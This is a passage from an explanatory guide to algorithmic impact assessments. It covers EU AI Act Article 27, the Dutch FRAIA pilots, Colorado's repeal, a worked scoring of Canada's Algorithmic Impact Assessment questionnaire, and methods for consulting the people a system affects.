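Assessors can reduce a comparison like this to one figure or show the gains and losses separately. Consultants in Menlo Park, California, chose one figure in 2016, when the city council was considering a large development. They converted the development's effects on schools, street safety and jobs into effects on the city budget, which made them comparable and gave the council a clear basis for a vote. In the carers' case, a single figure would hide the 50 losers, so the city should report both totals and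 say who loses. Elected councillors should decide whether ten extra claims justify those losses.

### Safeguards and the decision

The best safeguards remove a harm at its source. If the assistant never told residents that they were unlikely to qualify, and always explained how to apply, it would discourage far fewer carers, but staff would have to process more failed claims. A telephone line staffed by humans helps people the assistant serves badly, but only if they realise that something has gone wrong. Every safeguard needs a named owner, a budget and a deadline. Assessors should also record the harm that remains. In Wyoming, the consultants listed the permanent damage that no safeguard could fully prevent.

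The organisation can then approve the project, approve it with conditions, pilot it, postpone it or drop it. A project team can decide quickly, but it has usually spent months on the system and wants to launch it. A council committee can refuse the project, though it takes longer to decide and knows less about the software.

Data & Society considers it essential to separate the "actor", the party that must explain itself, from the "forum", the body that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. In environmental law, a company is the actor and a permitting agency is the forum. A company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself usually fills both roles, choosing which problems to address and how.

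### Publishing and reviewing

US law requires agencies to publish environmental impact statements and take comments on them. Companies generally choose whether to release their human rights assessments, so they can withhold unflattering ones. The city could reasonably withhold some material, such as trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and publish the rest. It should add a short summary in each language the assistant supports, since a public document can still be hard to read. Data & Society reports that US agencies publish their privacy assessments, but that ordinary readers often can't understand the technical language.

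The city should set a date for review and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new model version, a change in benefit rules, a jump in complaints or a plan to close the advice desk. Reviewers should compare forecasts with results. If the assessors predicted that 200 carers would be wrongly discouraged and the estimate from a sample of conversations is 900, the city should reconsider its decision to launch.

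### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this procedure compulsory under the name "fundamental rights impact assessment". According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer must produce the following before it first uses a high-risk system:

1. a description of the processes in which it will use the system;
2. the period and frequency of use;
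3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of what the developer has disclosed;
5. a description of human oversight;
6. the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

The deployer must update these elements when they change and send the results to its market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one carried out by the developer.

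The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. As the law firm Freshfields explains, these deployers must assess every type of system on the Act's list of high-risk uses except those for critical infrastructure, such as water supply and road traffic. Any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, must also do an assessment. Most other private companies, including those that use AI to hire, have no duty under Article 27.

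An EU city might not have to assess the benefits assistant. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, but this one only advises. Its developer might be able to declare it not high-risk under an exemption in Article 6(3). The EU's rights agency, FRA, wants that exemption read narrowly.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later. The Act will generally not apply to high-risk systems already in use on the new date unless their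 design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, points out that this exemption rewards developers for getting products onto the market before the deadline.

The amendment also gave Article 27 new paragraphs 4 and 5, but did not change the list of contents or the rules on who must assess. The new paragraphs concern data protection impact assessments, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the old wording, the rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection one. A deployer may now cite or copy in sections of its data protection assessment that already meet an Article 27 duty. The AI Office, the EU body that helps enforce the Act, must allow for this in the questionnaire template it has to produce.

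EDRi welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment, which it says industry had pressed lawmakers to remove or replace. It accepts cross-references that avoid real duplication, but fears that deployers will point to a data protection assessment and do nothing more. This worry seems reasonable, since in EDRi's experience most data protection assessments concentrate on data security, and some harms, such as closing the city's advice desk, don't involve personal data at all. But most of the Dutch bodies found completing both types of assessment redundant because so many questions overlapped. Cross-referencing is probably harmless if the deployer answers all six points for the system in question and the regulator checks the answers.

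Deployers who want to start earlier can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the civil society group ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities. It divides the work into five phases and states that the assessment must inform the decision to deploy, not merely justify it afterwards.

### Ten components as a test of completeness

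Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* compares five established types of impact assessment (environment, city budgets, human rights, privacy and data protection) and finds ten components common to all of them. An organisation can check its own plan for gaps against these components. The table phrases each one as a question and compares it with Article 27.

| Component | Question | Article 27 |
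|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | What law or accepted norm stands behind the assessment? | An EU regulation |
| Actor and forum | Who must answer for the system, and who can demand changes? | The deployer notifies a regulator but does not need its approval |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment? | First use of a high-risk system by certain deployers |
| Time frame | When does it happen, and how often? | Before deployment, with updates when facts change |
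| Public access | Who can read it? | The regulator; the article itself does not require publication |
| Public consultation | How can outsiders influence it? | Not among the required contents |
| Method | How do assessors predict effects? | A questionnaire |
| Assessors | Who does the work, and how independent are they? | The deployer |
| Impacts | Which measures stand in for harms? | The deployer chooses |
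| Harms and redress | What can an injured person do? | The deployer must describe its complaint mechanisms |

Article 27 is strong on legitimacy and timing, and weak on public access, consultation and the independence of assessors. On the forum it falls between the two, because a regulator that receives the results may act on them under other parts of the Act. A city that wanted a fuller process could add the missing parts voluntarily.

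An assessment process can include all ten components and still fail. According to Data & Society, a forum may have no power to order changes, or lawmakers may let companies decide how to show compliance, which tends to produce superficial checklists. Data & Society also declines to recommend one arrangement of the components because it thinks no single process will suit every application.

### What the Dutch pilots found

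The best account of algorithmic impact assessments in practice comes from the 2023 FRAIA pilots. Utrecht University and a government technology team guided fifteen assessments at municipalities, provinces, the tax administration, the military police and other bodies. One was unfinished when Straatman and colleagues reported on the pilots.

The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for an intake meeting and an evaluation. Between three and twenty people attended a session, and the researchers recommend four to eight. With two or three moderators, a group of the recommended size uses 30 to 55 hours of staff time in the sessions, not counting the time needed to prepare, write up the answers and follow up on them.

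Five hours is also too short for a thorough assessment. The government team told participants at the start that they would not complete a full FRAIA. The time was ample for many cases, but in others participants could discuss data quality or the algorithm's performance only in the abstract. Groups that still had design choices to make could not always keep to the timetable.

Organisations had more trouble with staffing the assessment than with its questions. They struggled to find a time when everyone could attend, and some that wanted to take part could not spare the staff until the following year. Groups that were too small had gaps in their knowledge, and in groups that were too large some people did not know why they were there. Many participants valued an outside moderator, who could ask basic questions and cut discussions short. The researchers suggest a shared pool of trained moderators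 for small organisations that will seldom need one.

Participants mostly found the exercise useful. Sceptics were "always positively surprised", and people said they learned from hearing lawyers, engineers and policy staff discuss the same system. In some cases the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough for the organisation to review the case with those responsible, even though no fundamental right was at stake. Participants also called the process slow and wanted a shorter form.

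This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The bodies volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the feedback and kept out the most controversial algorithms. Utrecht University wasn't a neutral judge, because it had written the questionnaire and teaches a course in it. Participants' satisfaction is also little indication of whether anyone else benefited. Members of the public seem to have played a small part. "Citizen" appears once in a long list of participants' roles, and some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add.

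### Colorado's repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required deployers to carry out annual impact assessments of systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and health care. The requirement never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026 (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*).

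Critics of the original law said it was unworkable, would stifle innovation, and would burden small companies most. The Trump administration argued that state laws against algorithmic discrimination threatened American competitiveness and imposed race- and sex-conscious mandates on developers. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, claiming it violated free speech and equal protection, and the federal government moved to join the case. The state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered xAI's request and legislators considered changes.

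EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement drops important safety and testing requirements. Besides the impact assessments, the legislature removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC adds that the new law exempts many likely users of these systems and gives individuals no right to sue.

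The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, and explain an adverse result within 30 days. People can then correct wrong data and ask for human review. These rights could help someone refused a loan a lot, but probably wouldn't help the resident who reads the city assistant's answer and never applies, because nobody has made a decision about her. An impact assessment might have identified her problem beforehand.

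Colorado's old duty never took effect, so it provides no evidence on whether the assessments would have prevented harm or what they would have cost. It does show how vulnerable such a duty is before it starts, because companies can already estimate their compliance costs, while most of the people who might benefit don't know that they might.

### Whether an assessment can stop a project

Critics of impact assessments, like those in Colorado, often complain that they are slow paperwork. Defenders usually reply that, of the four methods, only impact assessments can stop a project before anyone builds it. Red teams and auditors who test systems need a system that already exists.

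The reply is nearly right. Public consultation can also come first, but it doesn't by itself compare the assistant with two more advisers or establish who is accountable for the choice.

The larger difficulty is that an assessment stops a project only if the people who read it decide to act. The federal agency in Wyoming could have refused Anadarko a permit, but granted one after taking public comments and weighing conservation against energy production. Straatman and colleagues say that a bad result in a FRAIA is a reason to change or end a project, but they report no case in which an organisation ended one. Their pilots were a poor test, because nearly all the algorithms already existed when the sessions began, and Utrecht University did not normally see the completed forms. Still, the argument that assessments stop bad projects rests more on their potential than on evidence that they have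 done so.

The five hours of meetings in an assessment on the Dutch scale won't delay a software project much, though scheduling them for eight officials might. An assessment also costs little compared with a failed system. Suppose a thorough assessment costs $20,000, including preparation and consultation, and the contract is worth $1 million. The assessment pays for itself if it keeps the city from wasting the full contract one time in 50, even before counting any harm to residents.

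The objection that an assessment is only paperwork is more serious. If the city has already chosen its supplier and the project team approves its own form, the assessment isn't worth even $20,000. The council could avoid this by requiring the assessment before it releases the budget and asking for the cost of the extra advisers as an alternative. The short scan would be enough for a tool that corrects spelling in internal memos.

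## Worked example: scoring a system with Canada's questionnaire

The Canadian federal government has turned much of the impact assessment into a points score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels carry more duties.

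According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the directive, it covers simple software as well as AI, and it includes systems that only score a case or recommend an outcome to an official (*4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, slides, 2024). The benefits assistant would fall outside the directive because a city is not a federal institution. A federal version would probably fall outside it too, since the assistant advises residents and plays no part in officials' decisions.

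This example therefore uses another invented system. A federal department pays a benefit to people who look after a disabled relative. It wants software to read the claims and approve or refuse them, with no official involved in ordinary cases.

### From answers to an impact level

As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department is doing to mitigate it, worth up to 77. The last column of this table gives an invented score for the carers' system.

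| Risk area | Example of a topic | Questions | Maximum | Carers' system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Whether the programme attracts intense public scrutiny | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | Who developed the software | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether its workings are hard to explain | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The field it belongs to, such as social assistance or immigration | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Whether the effects on people are reversible | 20 | 52 | 32 |
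| Data | Whether the system uses personal information | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 95 |

Four of the mitigation questions are about consultation and are worth a total of 10 points. The other 37 are worth a total of 67 points and cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. For example, officials say whether a log will show which version of the software handled each claim, and whether claimants will be able to challenge a refusal.

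If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum (61.6 points, or 62 if scored in whole points), the department deducts 15% from the raw risk score. Otherwise, the raw score stays the same. The department then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything higher is Level IV (very high).

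With no deduction, the carers' system scores 95/169, or 56.2%, which is Level III. Now suppose the department earns 62 mitigation points:

- 62/77 = 80.5%, so the deduction applies
- 95 × 0.85 = 80.75
- 80.75/169 = 47.8%, which is Level II

The department's 61 points are 79.2% of the maximum, so it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. A single point could depend on a detail as small as whether the department publishes its process for handling outdated data.

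### What the change of level means for a claimant

The next table compares the two levels. Most of it comes from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The row on peer review (review by outside experts) follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
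| Final decision | The software may decide without direct human involvement | A person must decide, and people must be able to intervene at set points beforehand |
| Senior approval | None | The deputy head, who runs the department |
| Peer review | At least one expert | At least one expert |
| Explanation | A published, general account of common results | An individual explanation for anyone refused a benefit |
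| Notice | A plain-language notice that the department uses automation | The same notice, plus published documentation about the system |
| Staff training | Documentation on the system | Documentation and a completed course |

The government amended the directive in June 2025, so a department should check the current wording before relying on any row. The approval row is the most likely to differ, because in 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approve systems at Levels I and II. It also proposed stating explicitly that staff would check the quality of a Level II system and could override it, though the system could still make decisions on its own.

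One mitigation point therefore determines whether the department can use the carers' system as planned. At Level III, it would have to involve an official in every decision again. At Level II, the software could refuse a carer by itself, and the directive would entitle her only to a general explanation of how the system reaches such refusals, though other law might entitle her to more. She could still use whatever appeal the programme offers.

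The peer review requirement is the same at these two levels. At Level IV, a department needs at least two experts and two independent reports, and at Level I it needs no peer review.

### What the arithmetic permits

A threshold gives departments a clear target, and a department with 61 points may add a useful safeguard to reach 62. But 61 points have the same effect as zero, so a department well short of 62 gains nothing in its score from a modest improvement. Having 77 points also brings no more benefit than having 62.

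The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, because levels are about 25 percentage points wide and the deduction never exceeds 15. The official ranges leave small gaps, such as the one between 50% and 51%. If anything above 50% counts as Level III, and the other boundaries work in the same way, these are the raw scores for which the deduction matters:

| Raw risk score | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
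|---|---|---|
| 43 to 49 | II | I |
| 85 to 99 | III | II |
| 127 to 149 | IV | III |

A system with 149 of the 169 possible risk points can therefore end up at Level III. The deduction may matter more at the bottom of the scale, because a system that drops from Level II to Level I no longer needs peer review. No outside expert would check the mitigation answers that led to the deduction.

Some of those answers describe things that the department has to do anyway. The directive requires every department, whatever the level, to test and monitor its system's results and to tell people how they can challenge a decision. The questionnaire includes monitoring and appeals among its mitigation measures, so the deduction partly rewards a department for following the rules. The mitigation points also go into one total, whatever risk each measure addresses. Removing names from the data, for instance,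 protects carers' privacy but doesn't help a carer whom the software wrongly refuses.

Consultation has little weight in the score. A department that earned none of the 10 points for consultation could still get 67 of the 77, or 87%, and it could lose another five points and keep the deduction. In practice every department has to consult someone, because the directive requires it to talk to its own lawyers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists legal services among the "internal consultees" in the spring 2025 wording, so consulting them may well earn some of the points. The more realistic worry is that a department will consult its lawyers but no carers.

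Two features of the form reduce this worry somewhat. A department with 52 to 61 points from the other measures needs consultation points to reach 62, so for some projects those points decide the level. A department that doesn't consult the people most affected must also explain why on the form, and carers' organisations can challenge that explanation once it is public. But neither feature tests whether a consultation was good or changed anything.

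### When nobody knows the answer

Under the official instructions, departments should select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has, but incautious for risk questions, where not knowing the answer makes a system look safer.

Suppose the software company won't tell the department who collected its training data or how the model works, and the answers would have added 12 of the 95 risk points. The department follows the instruction and scores 83, or 49.1%, which is Level II even without mitigation. Because the company withheld this information, the department no longer needs an official to decide every claim.

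The 2025 wording partly deals with this problem. Officials can now answer "Unsure" when the form asks whether the training data is biased or represents the people the programme serves, and they must then explain why. This helps with the score only if "Unsure" earns more risk points than the safest answer. Other questions, including the one on who collected the training data, do not have this option.

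A related weakness is that no single answer can force a high level, however severe the effect it describes, because the scores are added together. The impact and decision areas together carry 60 points, so a system with the worst possible score in both and zero elsewhere would reach only 35.5%, or Level II. No real system would have that profile, but the limit on any single answer is hard to reconcile with the directive's description of Level IV, under which decisions often have irreversible and perpetual effects.

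The Canadian government publishes the questionnaire under an open licence, so the city or anyone else can reuse it and fix some of these problems. Reporting the raw score beside the final one would be sensible. Officials could also calculate the score twice, once with unknown answers scored at their lowest and once at their highest. For the carers' system that gives a range of 49.1% to 56.2%, so the department should get the facts from its supplier before it settles on a level. A separate rule could assign any system with a severe, irreversible effect to the top level.

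### Who checks the answers

Departments score themselves twice, at the start of the design phase and again just before launch. They publish the later version of the questionnaire in English and French on the government's open data website. Many mitigation questions begin "Will you" in the design version and "Have you" in the later one. A department can therefore earn points during design for measures it only plans to take, but it has to report before launch whether it took them.

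Peer review is the main outside check. Reviewers need about five years' relevant experience and may come from universities, other government bodies, civil society organisations or private firms. The department should look for both technical and ethical expertise. The peer review guide suggests allowing one to three months, far longer than the five hours of meetings in the Dutch pilots.

Reviewers begin by comparing the questionnaire answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should go no further until the department has dealt with them. This is the right place to start because a wrong level means the department is following the wrong rules. Reviewers then examine the data, the model, fairness, security and other matters, and write a report that separates major problems from minor ones. A reviewer who found that one claimed safeguard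 did not exist could move the carers' system from Level II back to Level III.

The department must publish the report, or a plain-language summary, before launch. It should also prepare a response, which the Government of Canada encourages but does not require departments to publish.

The reviewers' independence is limited. The department chooses them and may pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest. The guide also advises against using people from the same department. A reviewer under contract to the department is closer to a second-party assessor than a third-party one. The reviewer's report goes to the assistant deputy minister "for consideration", and the guide gives reviewers no power to stop a launch.

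### Why the government built it this way, and kept changing it

The levels follow an idea in administrative law that officials owe people a fair procedure, with more procedure required the more a decision affects someone's rights and interests. Sorting systems by impact lets the government require little of a minor tool and much more of one that decides who may enter the country. Besides protecting people, the directive's stated aims include efficiency and consistency.

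The government reviews the directive about every two years to keep up with technology and correct what has not worked. The form has grown as a result. An archived early version had around 57 questions, the version in use in 2024 had 85, and the May 2026 version has 106.

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the April 2023 amendments widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing and peer review, along with questions about why a department wants to automate and how automation would affect people with disabilities. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the internal review behind the amendments, had found that departments did not have to publish their peer reviews. It also found that the rules were unclear about when to release an assessment, so a department could in principle have published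 one after its system was already making decisions.

Outside critics objected to the questions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might go wrong. It also criticised subjective yes-or-no questions that left no room to elaborate, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high. The June 2025 revision added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. In the spring 2025 wording, the question about stakes is gone, and officials instead rate several kinds of impact on a four-step scale and explain their ratings. But they still answer only yes or no on whether the algorithm will be hard to explain, and the ratings remain the department's own judgement.

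The 2025 revision was also meant to make senior officials more accountable. In its proposals, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat aimed to "increase and verify" compliance, and suggested that an assistant deputy minister sign a report before each system's launch confirming that it met the directive. The Secretariat also wanted to stop departments from meeting the peer review requirement by publishing a system's specifications in an academic journal, because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover the full range of technical and ethical questions.

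### How well departments have complied

Departments were slow to submit assessments. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found only one, from the Treasury Board itself, and said that the defence department had reportedly skipped one. The count was only 18 when The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* appeared in 2024. By August 2024 it was 22, or about four a year since the directive took effect, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Nearly half came from the immigration department.

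That department also has the best official record. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary inquiry, states that nobody had found the department in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect score on the compliance questions in a government management review. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the department is describing itself and a perfect score depends on how closely the reviewers looked. Still, outsiders can at least check its published assessments.

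The government uses far more than 22 systems. Das and Ahmed (2026) counted 409 in its first AI Register, released in November 2025. But dividing 22 by 409 would not give a compliance rate. The two figures are more than a year apart, and the directive does not apply to many of the registered systems because they do not make or support decisions about individuals. The directive also covers simple software that an AI register may leave out. Officials compiled the register from existing sources, including the published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so systems missing from those sources could easily be missing from the register too.

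Older systems also complicate the count. The directive originally applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for Canadian AI compliance, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. Before that date, a department was not necessarily in breach if an older system had no assessment.

A better test would start with individual systems. A journalist or a carers' organisation could identify the registered systems that help decide who receives a benefit, look for their published assessments, and ask the department about any missing ones. Where an assessment exists, they could recalculate its level without the 15% deduction and check whether the result would have required a person to make the final decision.

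## How to consult the people a system affects

Canada's questionnaire gives departments points for consulting people, even if nothing changes as a result. An organisation that wants consultation to influence the system has to decide whom to include, how to reach them, when to ask, what to tell them, what to pay them and how much power to give them.

Gilman (2023), in *Democratizing AI*, draws eight principles from the record of public participation in fields such as anti-poverty programmes and environmental policy:

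1. Involve the public at every stage, beginning with the decision whether to adopt AI.
2. Remove practical barriers, and go out and find the people affected.
3. Give communities technical help, and treat them as experts on their own lives.
4. Budget for participation, and commit to acting on the results.
5. Say what the process is for and which decisions it can change.
6. Choose methods that suit the goal and the participants.
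7. Measure whether the process worked, by standards the public helped to set.
8. Make participation a legal duty that someone enforces.

An organisation can follow the first seven on its own. The eighth needs a legislature, and Gilman includes it so that participation does not depend on companies' goodwill.

### Whom to include

A consultation should include people who use the system, people it judges, bystanders and front-line staff. In the city's case, the woman who types in her questions is a user, and the assistant also judges her, in effect, when it tells her she is unlikely to qualify. Her father is a bystander. The advisers at the walk-in desk are the front-line staff, and they probably know best which rules people misunderstand.

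Project teams often miss some of these groups. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and found that most recruited either the system's intended users or the people who created and labelled its data. Some left out groups that were hard to engage and less directly connected to the system, such as the patients of healthcare workers who would use a new tool. Leaving out staff can also cause harm. Some child welfare agencies, for example, use algorithms to help decide where a child should live. According to *Which Humans?* (2025), a work on representation in AI, designing these systems without caseworkers, foster youth and foster families can make children less safe and drive caseworkers out of their jobs.

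People who cannot use a system are easy to overlook because they never appear in its logs. Gilman describes Joe Clark, who lost his food service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. The state's website required him to upload identity documents but did not work fully on a smartphone, his only way to get online. About a third of low-income people also get online only by phone, so testing the site with a handful of them would very likely have exposed the problem.

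The city should select members of small groups deliberately, because a random sample can miss them. If recent immigrants make up 5% of claimants and the city picks 12 claimants at random, the chance that it picks no recent immigrant is 0.95^12, or 54%. The city should reserve places for the groups that stand to lose most.

### Reaching people with little time or trust

Public hearings tend to attract people with money and free time. Gilman recommends meetings outside working hours, in places that are easy to get to, with food, childcare, transport and interpreters where people need them. Organisers of online sessions have to check that participants have a suitable device and know how to use it.

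Trust is harder to establish. Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers who had recruited people for AI projects, and all five relied heavily on personal contacts. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. Another said that an unexpected offer of payment could look like "weird marketing research", and that communities remember how a researcher's university has treated them. The problem is worse for a benefits office because it can stop people's money, and some claimants will reasonably wonder whether complaining about the assistant could affect their claim.

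Going through an organisation that claimants already trust, such as a carers' charity, helps with this, but the charity will have its own priorities and may have little staff time to spare. The interviewee who worried about marketing research also made cold calls, because staying with familiar contacts meant hearing from "the same people with the same interests". The city could find half the participants through the charity and look for the rest in libraries, clinics and the queue at the advice desk.

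### When to ask

The best time to start consulting people is before the organisation has committed to a decision. Gilman warns that once officials become attached to a decision, participation is mostly for show. Partnership on AI's *Making AI Inclusive* advises against waiting until much of the development is over to plan participation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many US state leaders ask how they will use AI without first asking whether they should.

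Participatory AI projects rarely involve people in building the model itself. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 such projects and found that 85 involved people in defining the problem, 72 in governance and 57 in evaluation, but only 16 in training a model and nine in developing one. This hardly matters for the city, because it is buying a finished model and most of what residents could usefully change lies outside it, such as whether the assistant may tell people they are unlikely to qualify and whether the advice desk stays open.

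The city should therefore consult residents during both rounds of its impact assessment, and again a few months after launch. The first round, before the city invites bids, is the only one in which it can easily follow residents' advice not to buy the system.

### What to disclose and what to pay

People need to know that a system exists before they can be consulted about it. Catalonia's prisons have used an algorithm called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and its scores can affect parole. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, report that the authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessment or its consequences.

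Participants also need to know the alternatives. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes survey after survey in which poor American mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else they could have asked for, and assumed that a modest request had the best chance. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. If the city asks claimants whether they would like an online assistant, many will say yes, but it would learn more by asking whether they would prefer that or two more advisers for the same money.

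Full disclosure is useless if nobody understands it. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives asked why a neighbourhood that was half black and half white would get four playgrounds in its white district and only two in its black one. An official answered with a long technical account of land costs, and the residents gave in, although federal observers could see fairer options within the budget. Participants should have an adviser who works for them. Gilman cites studies of environmental programmes in which technical advisers for affected communities led to better decisions and more public confidence.

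Partnership on AI regards all participation as labour that organisers should recognise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) suggests paying participants £20 to £30 an hour, which should cover preparation as well as meetings. A city that consults benefit claimants should check beforehand that the fee will not reduce anyone's benefits.

### How much power participants hold

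Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. Her article sorts participation into a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the result. The examples in this table apply the ladder to the benefits assistant.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Claimants join an advisory board whose real job is to endorse the launch |
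| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Claimants who object get a course in using websites |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The city sends out a leaflet about the assistant |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The city surveys claimants and promises nothing |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two claimants sit on a committee of eleven |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The city and a claimants' group negotiate the terms of use |
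| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants hold most of the seats on a committee that can stop the launch |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A claimants' organisation runs the advice service and decides whether to use AI |

The important line is between rungs 5 and 6, because citizens below it may speak and even be heard but cannot make officials act on what they say. Arnstein calls consultation a "sham" when nothing else accompanies it, because it lets officials show that they asked citizens without committing them to act on the answers. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials had already written a plan when they asked a largely hostile crowd to vote on it by show of hands, starting with whether anyone opposed a health clinic.

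Her own article includes a case where consultation worked. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead. So a low rung can produce a real change if officials are willing to learn, but residents have to rely on that willingness.

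Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification. Neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. A higher rung is also not always better. Claimants with full control of the assistant might neglect other residents who pay for it, and an elected council has some right to decide how to spend public money. For this system, partnership on the terms of use seems about right, with the council still deciding whether to buy it.

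### What each method yields and costs

| Method | What it yields | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | Many views and a public record, mostly from confident writers | Staff time to read and answer them |
| Interviews and workshops | Detailed accounts of how things go wrong | Pay, interpreters and a skilled facilitator |
| Standing panel | Members who learn the subject and remember old promises | A permanent coordinator, and the risk that members grow too close to officials |
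| Citizens' jury | A considered recommendation on a hard trade-off | Several days of each juror's time, plus expert witnesses |
| Co-design | Changes to the system itself | Months of work for participants and developers |
| Work through community organisations | People who would never answer the city | Fees to the organisations, whose own priorities affect who is heard |

In a citizens' jury, experts teach a small group about an issue over several days, and the group then deliberates, votes and makes recommendations. Another option is a standing body, such as Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients. Co-design goes further. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff together designed an algorithm for allocating donations. Public red-teaming events also involve outsiders, but they are there to try to break a system,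 not to say whether they want it.

According to Gilman, intensive methods generally have more influence on the outcome, but they exclude people who cannot spare the time. Combining methods reduces this problem. The city could begin with 20 paid interviews arranged through the carers' charity, ask a jury to choose between the assistant and the advisers, and publish the jury's reasoning for written comment. If the city bought the assistant, a small standing panel could review complaints.

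### A paid panel for health data

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worked out one such process in unusual detail. It designed an impact assessment for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned database of scans from England's National Health Service (NHS). Companies and researchers who wanted the scans would have to complete the assessment, and a data access committee would decide whether to give them access.

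The NHS AI Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, and teach them about algorithms and the database in a two-hour induction. Each application would then go to a three-hour workshop with 8 to 12 panellists. The developer would explain the system in plain English for 20 minutes and take questions. Panellists would spend the next 45 to 60 minutes discussing who could benefit and who could suffer, with help from an independent expert, while the developer listened and spoke only on points of fact. The panellists would then vote on which effects matter most, after which the developer could ask them to clarify.

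Afterwards the developer writes a plan to deal with the harms, and the panellists have two to four weeks to comment on it. They can also tell the committee whether they think the system should go ahead. A rapporteur sends the committee a separate account of the workshop after the panellists have checked it. This makes it harder for the developer to leave out an awkward objection.

For 30 panellists and five workshops, the institute estimates £13,800 to £20,700 in pay, £3,000 for recruitment and £2,000 to £4,000 for administration. The total is £18,800 to £27,700, or roughly £3,800 to £5,500 per application, before staff and venues. The pay estimate looks too high because it is based on all 30 panellists attending all five workshops. If 12 attended each workshop and reviewed only the plans they had discussed, they would work 312 hours in total instead of 690, and the pay would be £6,240 to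 £9,360.

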